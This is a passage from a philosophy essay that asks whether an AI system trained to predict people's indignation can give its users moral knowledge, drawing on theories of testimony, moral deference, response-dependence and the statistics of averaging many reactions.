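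The people in a training set are not exemplars, and an average of their feelings does not obviously have Gina's authority. Their sympathy is mostly of the unmodified kind, which responds more to one named child than to eight. Usually, no one knows which of them are reliable, either. Sreenivasan identifies a judge of kindness by looking for someone who reliably performs acts that anybody with the concept would recognise as kind, such as helping an old lady across the street. It is then reasonable to trust her on less obvious cases. A developer could imitate this by including some obvious cases in the questionnaire and giving more weight to people who reacted to them appropriately. However, ticking "angry" next to an obvious cruelty is much easier than being generous, which is how Gina earned her reputation.

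That reputation also covers only generosity. Sreenivasan thinks very few people are reliable about all of morality, partly because that requires weighing one virtue against another. A large data set will include indignation at cruelty, unfairness and bad manners, so the argument would extend better to a narrow predictor, such as one trained on how experienced dementia nurses feel about unkindness to patients.

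Gina must also be a better judge than the person who defers to her. The system has no moral judgment of its own, but its user does, and she is probably an ordinary member of the same public as the crowd. Unless combining many reactions improves on the individual ones, the user has no reason to think the crowd is a better judge than she is. Gina also responds to the host's actual problem, including the baby and the size of the flat, whereas nobody in the data has responded to the porter.

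### What a testifier needs

The link from the system to its user raises different difficulties, because the system usually produces a sentence, or at least a label, that reads as a claim about the act. Iizuka (2024) reports in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that philosophers generally agree that a testifier must have some special characteristic, but differ on whether it is belief, intention or responsibility. Freiman finds three common assumptions: that testifiers intend to testify, that others can hold them to standards of rationality and responsibility, and that others can trust them. Sanford Goldberg, for example, observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of it, but not the computer. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on the ground that only trust can be betrayed.

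Bernard Williams, whom Álvarez and Espinosa discuss, argued in 1973 that machines could make assertions only in a metaphorical sense. He reasoned that a person can say what she does not believe, but a machine whose output failed to match its internal state would merely have broken down. The contrast is less clear for language models, which can produce falsehoods without malfunctioning, although that does not make the falsehoods lies.

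If these conditions are correct, the system does not testify, though it may still inform people. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who discovers the voice is automated still has her reason to believe the announcement.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for such cases. A person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if an AI's output states something true or allows her to infer it, no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering the output, and receiving it is like receiving the same testimony from a human. The AI needs no intentions, and responsibility lies with the many people and institutions behind it rather than with the AI.

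A chatbot's sentence "What the porter did was wrong" could meet these conditions. A red label on the porter's file would meet them less clearly, because it is less like being told something by a person. But if the same system produced both, the user would have equally good grounds for believing either. Likeness to a human speaker affects how she experiences the verdict, not whether she should accept it. Iizuka makes a related complaint that Freiman's earlier category of "technology-based beliefs" lacked a substantive account of when such beliefs are justified.

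Iizuka uses a simple model to show how someone might do well with an imperfect source. Suppose that a proportion *a* of an AI's statements are true. The user tells true statements from false ones with probability *b*, believes those that seem true to her, and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a belief she forms in this way is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user sorts its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the beliefs she forms will be true. If she can only guess (*b* = 0.5), the figure is 60%, the same as the AI's own reliability. Filtering therefore does not help the user who most needs to defer. The model also assumes that she is as good at catching the AI's mistakes as at recognising its successes. That is doubtful here, because a system trained on public reactions will tend to miss the kinds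 of cruelty that she and most other people miss.

### The testimony gap

A more radical objection starts from responsibility. Most philosophers who have considered the matter deny that machines can be morally responsible for what they do. When nobody else can fairly be blamed either, there is a "responsibility gap". Robert Brandom holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it with reasons. If both claims are right, a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is testimony only if a human vouches for it. The responsibility gap then leads to a "testimony gap" when no human does.

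Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Anyone who knows about the training can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. But the parrot does not know that red things are coloured or that a red thing is not green, and it cannot justify what it says. On this argument, the system's verdict on the porter is like the squawk. It may be good evidence for someone who knows how the system works, but it is not a claim that anyone can take on trust.

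It is harder to vouch for a moral verdict than for a train time. A developer who has tested the system can vouch that it predicts people's reactions with a certain accuracy. But if the hospital suspends the porter because of the verdict and he asks what he did wrong, the accuracy figure is not an explanation. Someone has to vouch for the claim that he acted wrongly, and to do that she needs either her own moral judgment or a bridge premise. A manager who could judge the act from the file might not have needed the system, and one who could not would be vouching for a claim she had no means of defending.

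The objection relies on Brandom's demanding account of assertion. Anyone who thinks reliability is enough for knowledge can reply that the railway passenger knows when her train leaves, no matter who is responsible for the announcement. I find this reply convincing about knowledge, but it doesn't remove the hospital's obligation to give the porter a reason.

### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

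Lackey's best-known example concerns Stella, a devout creationist who teaches ten-year-olds. Stella believes that evolutionary theory is false, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares her notes from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella does not know this, because she does not believe it, but her pupils seem to come to know it. Iizuka reports that, on Lackey's view, the testimony must be reliable, but the testifier need not have the knowledge that the hearer gains.

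The example only partly supports the case for the system. Stella lacks belief, but she understands the theory and could answer questions about it, whereas the system supposedly does not grasp value. The man with the red jumper is a better comparison because he lacks phenomenal grasp of redness, yet the shop assistant still learns the colour from him. Together, the two cases suggest that a messenger needs neither belief nor phenomenal grasp.

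Both of them, however, pass on what someone else knows. Biologists know what Stella teaches, and the man's wife has seen the jumper. If many people have judged, and know, that mocking confused patients is wrong, a system that repeats their judgment could pass on their knowledge. But nobody knows anything about the porter's act that the system could repeat. Stella's case would be parallel if she classified a fossil that no biologist had examined, using habits picked up from books she disbelieves. Her pupils might learn what the fossil was if her habits were good enough, but the knowledge would start with her classification.

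Lackey does not extend her account to machines. She holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Someone who uses Stella to defend the system therefore has to accept what Lackey says about reliability but reject her requirement that the source be a person.

### Google Morals

Even if users can gain moral knowledge from a system, many people would be uneasy about getting it that way. Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as Google Maps gives directions. Relying on Google Maps seems reasonable, but relying on Google Morals to decide whether to eat meat seems somehow wrong, even if the user knows its answers are reliable.

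Philosophers discuss this unease as a puzzle about pure moral deference, which means believing a moral claim on someone's word when one already has the relevant non-moral facts. Sarah McGrath describes the person who defers as treating someone else as having purely moral information that she lacks. *Moral Testimony* (Fletcher 2016) adapts an example of McGrath's in which someone knows everything relevant about the death penalty that her friend knows, and has thought about it carefully without finding it wrong. She then concludes that it is wrong just because the friend told her. McGrath argues that the oddness of this is a problem for moral realists, because if some people know moral facts better than others, deferring to them should be as ordinary as asking for directions.

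Many uses of the system would be less troubling. Fletcher points out that adults already have many beliefs about which facts make an act wrong, so they can use a bare verdict as a clue. A manager who saw the porter's file flagged might reread it, notice the filming, and judge for herself. Howell, too, is less troubled when someone asks a priest to weigh values they share. Howell's worry may still apply to a predictor trained on the user's own past reactions, even though that seems like a case of shared values. Howell finds something wrong even with a person who has lost her moral beliefs, discovers that she used to think abortion wrong, and readopts the belief for that reason alone.

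Alison Hills thinks the problem is a lack of moral understanding. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong and, if told that it is wrong, give the right reasons. They can do both for a similar act with slightly different reasons. Hills thinks people need this understanding for good character and for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons.

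A user who accepts a verdict without an explanation need not acquire any of these abilities. The predictor itself seems to have some of them, since it can reach a verdict from a description, even for new acts that resemble old ones. But a classifier that only gives verdicts cannot follow or give explanations. It closely resembles Howell's character Unsophisticated Ursula, who reliably does the right thing, has appropriate feelings and gives good advice, but is poor at explaining any of it. Howell finds her admirable and concludes that understanding cannot be all that matters.

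Another of Howell's characters, Urkel, understands moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and works out the rest himself. A language model that took its basic verdicts from human data and then explained them fluently would resemble Urkel, whom Howell considers seriously deficient despite his understanding. The classifier resembles Ursula but lacks her feelings, which are a large part of what Howell admires in her.

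Howell's own explanation is that a virtue combines belief with feeling and motivation, and deference supplies only the belief. Someone who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still be bored by it. A psychopath could gain justified moral beliefs from Google Morals and remain indifferent to suffering. Howell does not conclude that people should refuse to defer, since refusing may lead them to do something worse. He thinks deference can reveal a fault in a person's character, or leave her with a belief disconnected from the rest of her character. The hospital manager might believe, correctly, that the porter wronged his patient and feel nothing on the patient's behalf.

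### The case for deferring anyway

Sreenivasan accepts that people who defer fall short of an ideal, but denies that this is an objection to deferring. If the host cannot see why Gina is right, he can defer, guess or do nothing. None of these will give him understanding, so he loses none by deferring. If he could and should have worked out the answer, his mistake was not trying, and he would have made the same mistake if he had guessed. This argument defends a user who consults the system because she is stuck, but not one who consults it to save herself the trouble of thinking.

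Paulina Sliwa questions whether moral deference differs from deference on other subjects. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) explains that part of Sliwa's argument is that many of the disturbing examples reveal an ignorance that would be disturbing in any subject. An adult who has to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong is like one who has to be told that two and two make four. Other examples involve controversial questions, and Sliwa thinks that relying on one person's word about those is a problem outside morality too.

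Fileva replies that if both obvious and controversial moral questions cause trouble, it is unclear which ones people may safely defer on. She also points to a difference that Sliwa's argument does not remove, which is that people may let a friend calculate the tip merely for convenience, but may not let the friend do their moral thinking for that reason. Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can overturn. One such reason, given by David Enoch, is that getting the answer right may matter more than reaching it oneself when the stakes are high.

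Karen Jones describes another case, in which Peter shares a cooperative house with several women, who reject some applicants for a room because they find them sexist or racist. Peter is bad at noticing sexism and racism. Jones thinks he can learn from the women's judgment and ought to rely on it, even where he cannot see what they see. Peter lacks something close to what the perceptual theory says emotion provides, so his case is a promising model for a user who takes moral guidance from other people's reactions. A system trained on the reactions of many women might help him when his housemates were away. But he knows his housemates, has seen how they judge people, and can ask them what he missed. If he asks often enough, he may start to notice such things himself.

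The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that people seek first-hand understanding on questions of value but defer to authorities on practical questions. Kallestrup and Cavasin (2025), in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, find this division too simple. They hold that people defer on both kinds of question, and that someone can think for themselves while deferring to others for knowledge they cannot acquire alone. On that view, Peter's reliance on his housemates need not make him less independent.

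### Disapproving on another's word

Laura Callahan also thinks that testimony fails to convey moral understanding, but on her account this understanding includes responding to moral reasons with appropriate feelings and motives, as well as grasping them intellectually. If she is right, a system could explain every verdict very well and its users might still lack part of first-hand moral understanding.

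Fletcher argues that moral sentiments are at least difficult to form on testimony alone. People can't resent someone at will, even for a large reward, because resentment responds to something that person seems to have done. Fletcher thinks this difficulty helps explain why it sounds normal to say "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" about a stadium, but strange to say "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me."

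In *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, Wodak (2021) argues that testimony can nevertheless give people reasons to approve or disapprove. Suppose Wei, who is highly reliable, reports having seen someone do something wrong, while Xiao, who is just as reliable, reports only having seen someone do something. A hearer has more reason to disapprove of the act Wei reported, though the reports differ only in the word "wrong". The hearer would have less reason to disapprove if Wei were less reliable, and more if Wei were extremely reliable and called the act monstrous.

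One objection is that the same method would give people a reason to laugh whenever they heard that somebody told a funny joke. Wodak answers that the method works only where the comparison produces the relevant intuition. A person who hears that a joke was funny does not seem to have more reason to laugh than one who hears only that somebody spoke. A critic could still say that Wei's report gives the hearer a reason to believe that disapproval would be appropriate, but that she has no reason to feel it until she knows what happened.

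Wodak and Fletcher can both be right, because someone can have good reason to feel something and still be unable to feel it. A manager who knew that the system was reliable about wrongness would have a reason to disapprove of the porter, and reading the file might make her feel that disapproval. The system may have received the same kind of testimony from people in its data, but if it has no feelings, it cannot respond by disapproving.

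Testimony could give the system at most knowledge of acts that people have actually judged, and only if it has beliefs. A user could gain from the system a verdict worth believing, and perhaps a reason to disapprove, but not the understanding or feeling of someone who saw the act. The user would also lose a safeguard that ordinary testimony provides. Suppose the visitor learns that the patient and the care worker shared an old joke, and takes back her judgment that the mockery was wrong. Anyone who believed that judgment on her word should now reconsider, and she can tell them so. But the system's verdicts will still reflect her original report until a developer corrects the record and retrains the system.

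## Whether the system only infers value from predicted reactions

Nobody has yet judged what the porter did, so the system cannot have learned from anyone's word that it was wrong. It could still reach that verdict by inference. Written out, the argument is:

1. People who saw the porter's act would feel indignation at it.
2. If people would feel indignation at an act in such conditions, the act is wrong.
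3. So the porter's act was wrong.

The reaction predictor supplies premise 1. In the case of the care worker's mockery, a manager could establish that premise without a predictor by asking the people who were in the room. Premise 2, the bridge premise, needs another source, because a record of how angry people were does not show whether they were right to be angry.

### Who supplies the bridge premise

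Often the developer supplies the bridge premise, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the predictor estimates the average anger that people would report on a seven-point scale, and the developer has it display "wrong" whenever the estimate exceeds five. That threshold is a bridge premise. A threshold of four would cover a good deal of ordinary rudeness, and a threshold of six would miss much real unkindness, so choosing one is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one. If the developer displays only the number, the decision passes to the manager who treats 5.6 as grounds for suspending the porter. A language model might also supply the premise, since its training text includes many people who treat outrage as a sign of wrongdoing, along with many who warn against doing so.

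Premise 2 is too strong as it stands, because people also feel indignant at innocent acts. A more careful version would claim only that indignation makes wrongness probable. Let *w* be the proportion of wrong acts among those the system assesses, *h* the probability that people would be indignant at a wrong act, and *f* the probability that they would be indignant at an innocent one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an act is wrong, given that people would be indignant at it, is

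*wh* / (*wh* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 80% and *f* is 10%. If half the acts are wrong, indignation makes it 89% likely that a given act is wrong. If only one act in twenty is wrong, the figure is 30%. Prediction adds further errors. If a predictor is right about people's reactions nine times in ten, whether or not the act is wrong, the two figures fall to about 80% and 18%.

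The developer can measure how often the predictor is right about people by asking them, but she cannot measure *h* or *f* that way. She would need a set of acts already sorted into wrong and innocent, and whoever sorted them would have used some other access to wrongness. What could justify the bridge premise therefore depends on what wrongness is.

### If wrongness does not depend on reactions

Robust realists hold that values exist independently of human responses, as shapes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of a tennis ball, which looks spherical because it is roughly a sphere, and one can define a sphere without mentioning eyesight. On this view, indignation is at best a fallible sign of wrongness, and the bridge premise is an empirical generalisation, like "a rash of this kind usually means measles". Doctors could establish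 this about measles because they can detect the virus without looking at the rash. Rationalists have a comparable check, because they think people can discover by reasoning that some acts are wrong. Milona traces all substantive knowledge of value to emotion, so he can only check some emotions against others.

Realists also have to explain why emotions would track wrongness at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on sentimentalism raises this problem for Sabine Roeser, who holds that moral emotions directly apprehend facts outside the natural world. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, describes a related argument that emotions evolved to promote biological fitness, not to track moral truths. This might matter for anger, which Robert Frank suggests benefits people because others hesitate to cheat someone known to retaliate even when doing so harms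 them. If anger works this way, it might respond most strongly to people who could cheat us again, and the porter is no threat to most people who would read about him.

This argument casts as much doubt on what people learn from their own indignation as on what a system learns from it. If the argument fails because emotions track wrongness fairly well, the same fact supports the bridge premise. A realist who trusts human indignation therefore has some reason to trust an accurate prediction of it. The ancient Stoics would have had much less reason, because they thought that only virtue is good and only vice is bad, and that ordinary grief over an illness therefore involves a false judgment. If they were right, a system could predict grief perfectly and learn nothing from it about what is bad.

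### If value is what people are disposed to feel

Other philosophers think that value is response-dependent, meaning that a thing's value consists in how suitable observers respond, or would respond, to it. Dispositionalists explain value the way many people explain colour. On a simple version, yellow is whatever has the power to look yellow to normal people in standard conditions, and funny is whatever has the power to amuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form, on which an action has a moral property *M* if and only if subject *S* would have response *R* to it in circumstances *C*. If *S* is normal people and *R* is indignation, the bridge premise is true by definition. In the formula above, *h* becomes 1 and *f* becomes 0, so only the predictor's errors remain. The nine-in-ten predictor's warnings would be right 90% of the time if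 half the acts were wrong, but only 32% of the time if one in twenty were.

An accurate prediction comes closest to settling the matter on this view, but the simple form of the view is hard to believe. It implies that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, whereas C. D. Broad thought we should say instead that people had become worse. It also implies that someone can be wrong about morality only by being wrong about what she would feel, so the way to correct moral errors would be better introspection or a good reaction predictor.

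Most dispositionalists appeal to ideal conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions, then asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Michael Smith (1989) offers a dispositional theory of rightness and thinks such a theory derives partly from a theory of value. So even a perfect forecast of what people would value under ideal conditions might not show which acts are right without a further step.

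Roderick Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. Firth chose these traits by asking whose moral judgments people already discount. A developer could likewise bring the data closer to the ideal by discarding reports from people who knew only some of the facts or were friends of the porter. But nobody has recorded an ideal observer's reaction, so the system would have to extrapolate to a kind of person who is not in its data, and the developer could not test the result. Idealising the observer makes dispositionalism plausible, but it also removes the easy check on premise 1 that made the simple version attractive.

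Defining the circumstances as whichever ones lead people to react correctly would make the bridge premise certain but useless, because identifying those circumstances would require already knowing which acts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with shapes. A shape is circular if and only if perfect trackers of circularity would believe that it is, but this is true only because the definition already assumes facts about circles.

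David Wiggins suggests another repair. He ties value to the sentiments that are normal now, so that later approval of slavery could not make it right. A predictor that nobody retrains does something similar by accident. If the public came to find the mockery of confused patients funny, the old predictor would still classify it as wrong, while a retrained one would reflect the public's new reaction. Peter Railton objects to Wiggins's repair because he thinks what is good for people changes with their sensibilities, much as what tastes sweet to them does. But he thinks cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, because its wrongness depends on its bad consequences. If Railton is correct, the old predictor would gradually become less accurate about what nursing home residents enjoy but would stay right about cruelty.

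### If value is what merits a response

Mark Johnston objects to dispositional theories on the ground that saying people would value something under certain conditions describes it without commending it. John McDowell keeps the comparison with colour but adds that a valuable thing merits the response as well as causing it. His view is therefore a fitting-attitude theory, which explains value in terms of fitting attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fitting-attitude theorists agree with dispositionalists that nobody can understand funniness without reference to amusement, but they agree with realists that even normal people in standard conditions can be wrongly amused. To call something funny is to endorse amusement at it, "not to report or predict it". A reaction predictor only predicts reactions, so the bridge premise would have to add that people's indignation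 in such conditions is mostly fitting.

A sincere reaction can be unfitting. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, imagines someone who laughs at a story told by an attractive date. When he retells it to a friend the next day, he realises that neither the story nor her delivery was especially funny. He had been enjoying the evening and wanted to get on with her. An excellent joke may also not amuse him if he detests the person telling it. D'Arms argues that people distinguish what is funny from what seems funny to separate responses to fairly stable features of things from responses due to mood and circumstance.

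A predictor trained on laughter at dinner would correctly predict laughter at the date's story. The developer could instead question the diners the next day, or collect reactions to the same story told by many different people. This would bring the system closer to what D'Arms calls a sense of humour, a more stable subset of a person's tendencies to find things funny. But the stable tendencies are not necessarily the right ones. D'Arms notes that people's tendency to share the amusement of those they like may itself be robust enough to count as a pattern. The data will contain that pattern too, so someone has to judge which reasons for laughing are comic.

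The same problem arises for indignation. A developer could change one detail of the porter's story at a time and see how the predicted anger changes. Suppose it falls when the patient is not confused and rises when the porter has a foreign accent. Most people would regard the effect of the confusion as reasonable and the effect of the accent as prejudice. The experiment would show both effects, but the developer would need her own moral judgment to tell which was reasonable and which was prejudice.

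Asking people whether indignation would be appropriate can still mislead the system, because "appropriate" is ambiguous. In one philosophical example, an evil demon threatens to hurt everyone who does not admire it. They have an excellent reason to admire the demon, though it is not admirable. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, say that an emotion fits when its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. Envy of a colleague who won a coveted promotion can therefore fit even if it is petty or unwise. A nurse who is asked whether anger at a senior consultant's cruelty would be appropriate may say no, because she could lose her job for getting angry. If enough nurses answer this way, the system will learn that powerful people's acts seldom merit anger.

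The developer also cannot use D'Arms and Jacobson's account as an independent check on the bridge premise. Indignation presents an act as wrong, so on their account it is fitting only if the act is wrong, which is what the system was supposed to find out. McDowell accepts this kind of circularity and calls the property and the response "siblings", with neither prior to the other. Adam Smith tried to avoid it by holding that only the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator provide a precise measure of fittingness. This again gives the system reactions to predict, but the data contain none from Smith's spectator, just as they contain none from Firth's ideal observer.

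Müller's *Response-Dependent Normative Properties and the Epistemic Account of Emotion* argues against the view that people normally become aware of properties like being contemptible through emotion. If an act is contemptible because it gives people reason to feel contempt, then recognizing that it is contemptible should be able to lead them to feel contempt. But if they find out that it is contemptible by feeling contempt, they already have the feeling that the discovery was supposed to guide them to. Müller compares this to a cardboard box with "Please tear open" written on the back of the flap, which nobody can read until they have torn it open. One possible reply is that the property gives people who already feel contempt a reason to go on feeling it. Müller answers that the reason to feel contempt is not conditional on already feeling it. He accepts that people can sometimes learn from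 testimony that something is contemptible and then feel contempt, but thinks that defenders of the view have to treat these cases as exceptions.

A machine that gives its verdict before the user has felt anything avoids this timing problem, because it could tell her what is written on the back of the flap. To do so, it would have to tell her that the porter's act merits indignation, since a forecast that she will probably feel indignant doesn't give her that information.

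If Müller is right that indignation follows an earlier recognition, the bridge premise supports an inference from effect to cause, which is easier to defend than treating the feeling as an authority. But Müller does not explain how people achieve that recognition. His argument also assumes that these properties are deontic, meaning that they bear on what people ought to feel or have reason to feel. Howard (2023) reports in *Notes to Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* that this is controversial, since Berker places fittingness in its own category, neither deontic nor evaluative. And the argument does not apply to perceptualists who think that emotions detect values that do not depend on emotion, which may include injustice.

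### If a verdict voices an attitude

Expressivists think that moral judgments express sentiments rather than describe them, as Kauppinen explains. If they are right, premise 1 is a belief about people, while the conclusion expresses disapproval of the porter. Having a belief about what others would feel is not the same as disapproving of him. When a system without attitudes displays the word "wrong", it either reports what the public would call wrong or produces a word that would express disapproval if a person used it.

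The system's user can supply the attitude it lacks. According to Michael Ridge's "ecumenical expressivism", a moral judgment combines a commitment to certain standards with an ordinary belief about what they require. A manager might disapprove in general of whatever would make informed and impartial people indignant, and the system could supply the belief that the porter's act would do so. The judgment would be the manager's, and her general disapproval would take the place of the bridge premise.

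It is less clear whether a system could itself disapprove of an act. A system that consistently refuses to help with acts it classifies as wrong has something like a policy against them. The system may disapprove of those acts if disapproval is no more than such a policy, but presumably not if disapproval involves feeling.

Expressivism also changes what it would mean to justify the bridge premise. Simon Blackburn holds that whether a moral claim is mistaken is itself a moral question. On this view, when the manager asks whether people's indignation shows that an act is wrong, she is asking whether to side with them, and she cannot settle that from statistics about their reactions.

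### Reading an instrument

A thermometer infers nothing, since its mercury simply expands, but philosophers disagree about whether the person reading it infers the temperature. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) contrasts two accounts. On Keith Lehrer's account, the person infers that the reading is true from background knowledge about the thermometer's reliability. Ernest Sosa holds that ordinary people gain knowledge from phones and satellite navigation, despite having little idea how they work, because these devices are reliable. On Sosa's account, a manager might know that the porter acted wrongly without considering the bridge premise, as long as the system reliably tracks wrongness, whereas on Lehrer's she would need grounds for accepting that it does.

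Freiman and Miller reply that Sosa's perfectly reliable instrument is a fiction, because people make instruments reliable by comparing them with one another. They take a historical example from Hasok Chang. Early thermometers filled with water or mercury could agree at 0 and 100 degrees but differ in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had no independent way to tell which was right. They used what they knew about the likely causes of the discrepancy to adjust the thermometers to agree as closely as possible, then chose the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Standard time still depends on this sort of comparison. It comes from a weighted average of atomic clocks that run at slightly different rates, and specialists recalibrate the clocks when they drift too far apart.

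A developer could try to justify a bridge premise in the same way, without first deciding what wrongness is. She would treat blatant cruelty and simple kindness as fixed points. For cases between them, she could compare predicted indignation with people's considered judgments, moral theories and the views of experienced dementia nurses, then look for the cause of each disagreement and correct whichever source seemed to be at fault. For the old joke between the patient and the care worker, the system would predict high indignation, a nurse who knew them both would see no harm, and the cause of the difference would be easy to find.

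This is the most promising justification, but it works less well for wrongness than for temperature. Physicists had theories of how water and mercury expand, but theories of what distorts indignation are cruder and often rest on disputed moral assumptions. Also, if the sources share a bias, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Whether the network infers

Engineers call any run of a trained network "inference", whether or not the network reasons. The network's output follows from its input by fixed steps, as a thermometer's does, but there are far more steps, and they can combine several features of a description, such as whether the patient was confused and whether the porter was filming. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) examines what kind of knowledge deep learning produces, using Gilbert Ryle's concept of "knowing how", the kind of knowledge held by a cyclist who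 can balance but cannot state the principles of balance. This seems a good description of a classifier, and of Mr. Jaded, the teacher who recognises rudeness without feeling anything or being able to state his principles.

A person who infers can keep premise 1 and give up the conclusion if she learns that people would be indignant at the porter only because of his accent. A classifier trained to go straight from descriptions to "wrong" has no separate premises to keep or give up, so it will repeat its verdict until somebody retrains it. A language model comes closer to inferring, because it can write out the argument, state that indignation at an accent is no evidence of wrongdoing, and withdraw its verdict. Whether it is really inferring depends on whether the written steps help to produce the verdict or merely accompany it.

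Such a system could know its conclusion even if it feels nothing. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that phenomenal experience is not required for knowledge as philosophers have traditionally analysed it, which is justified belief that is true and not merely by luck. Anyone who denies that machines can know things because they lack experience therefore has to change that analysis. The system would still need a justified belief, however, and its moral conclusion would be no better justified than the bridge premise.

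Sosa also describes a more demanding kind of knowledge, which, according to *Knowing Full Well* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, requires that success derive sufficiently from the agent's own assessment of the chances of success. A predictor that estimates its confidence and gives no answer about unfamiliar acts partly meets this requirement. But its confidence is about what people would feel. It could be 99% certain that the public would be indignant at an innocent act, and that figure would not warn the manager that the indignation was misplaced.

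### Whether inferring is a fault

People infer much of what they know about morality. Someone who learns that a factory locks its workers in at night can conclude that this is wrong without feeling anything at that moment. Philosophers who base moral knowledge on emotion accept this, because they hold only that emotion supplies the basic moral truths from which people reason. Milona and Naar even say that a woman who reads about the porter and feels indignant has to infer that he acted wrongly. So pointing out that the system infers value is hardly a criticism of it.

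The more serious problem is what the system infers from. The woman reasons partly from the fact that the porter misdirected a confused man and filmed him, whereas the argument at the start of this section relies only on how people would react. The difference is like that between a doctor who recognises measles from a child's rash and a neighbour who concludes that the child is ill because the parents look frightened. The neighbour may be right, and justified, without having any idea what the illness is. Dispositionalism doesn't remove this defect, although it makes the reaction part of what wrongness is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, response-dependence theorists still distinguish the rightness of an act from the features that make it right. The porter's act was wrong because of how he treated his patient, which the two premises don't mention.

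A system could repair this by citing those features, as a language model easily can, but it would still need a reason to think that they make an act wrong. If the perceptual theory is true, seeing the mockery and feeling indignation gives a person such a reason, without any premise about how reliable her indignation is. The system needs that premise unless simple dispositionalism is true, and it can get support for it only from people who have already judged some acts to be wrong.

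## What combining many people's reactions can and cannot add

One visitor's indignation is weak evidence that the care worker's mockery was wrong, because she may be tired, dislike him, or get upset easily. A training set contains many people's reactions, and some of their errors should cancel out. How much more reliable the combined reaction is than hers depends on which errors cancel.

### Noise and shared bias

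Suppose people rate acts from −10, the strongest disapproval, to +10, the strongest approval, and that each act merits a particular rating. One person's reaction is then

*r* = *v* + *b* + *e*,

where *v* is the rating the act merits, *b* is a shared bias, meaning an error that most people make in the same direction, and *e* is individual noise, which varies from person to person and averages zero. If *n* people react independently and their noise has a standard deviation of σ, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. The bias does not shrink at all, because every reaction contains it.

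Suppose the mockery merits −6, but people have grown so used to jokes about confused old people that they typically react at −4.5. The bias is then 1.5. If σ is 2 and 400 people react, the noise in their average is only 0.1, but the average is still off by about 1.5. If the developer added another 400 people, that would reduce the noise further without correcting the bias.

Averaging still reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error in this example, from 2.5 for one person to 1.5 for the crowd. An ordinary member of the public who consults the crowd is therefore consulting a better judge than herself, which was Sreenivasan's condition for deferring. Sixteen people already bring the error down to about 1.6, so a developer with a few dozen reactions to each act would do better to look for people with different biases than to recruit more people with the same ones.

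The gain from averaging disappears if everyone errs in the same direction. According to *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015), when every individual overestimates, or every individual underestimates, the error of the average equals the average of the individual errors. If everyone who saw the mockery took it too lightly, their average reaction would be no more accurate than a typical onlooker's.

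A bias of the same size for every act would do little harm, because the acts would keep their order and the developer could move her threshold to correct for it. Biases that vary from act to act do more harm. For example, people may be too lenient about teasing and too harsh on a porter with a foreign accent, and no single change to the threshold would correct both errors.

Noise can also behave like bias if it is correlated between people, as it might be if a scandal about hospital porters were in the news the week the volunteers filled in their forms. If the correlation between any two people's noise is ρ, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 400 people's reactions has noise of 0.64 instead of 0.1, about as much as the average of ten independent people's. Recruiting more people cannot reduce it below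 0.63.

### Counting votes

A manager who only wants to know whether an act was wrong can count votes instead of averaging ratings. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows that if judges decide independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Forty-one such judges are enough to match one exemplar who is right 90% of the time.

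If each judge is right only 40% of the time, however, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so the manager would do much better to ask one judge at random.

Both figures assume independence, which is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret voting does not secure it, because people who never speak to each other can still be affected by the same misleading evidence, concepts or hot room. Volunteers who read the same two-line description of the mockery share all their evidence about it. If the description leaves out the old joke between the patient and the care worker, nearly all the volunteers will make the same mistake.

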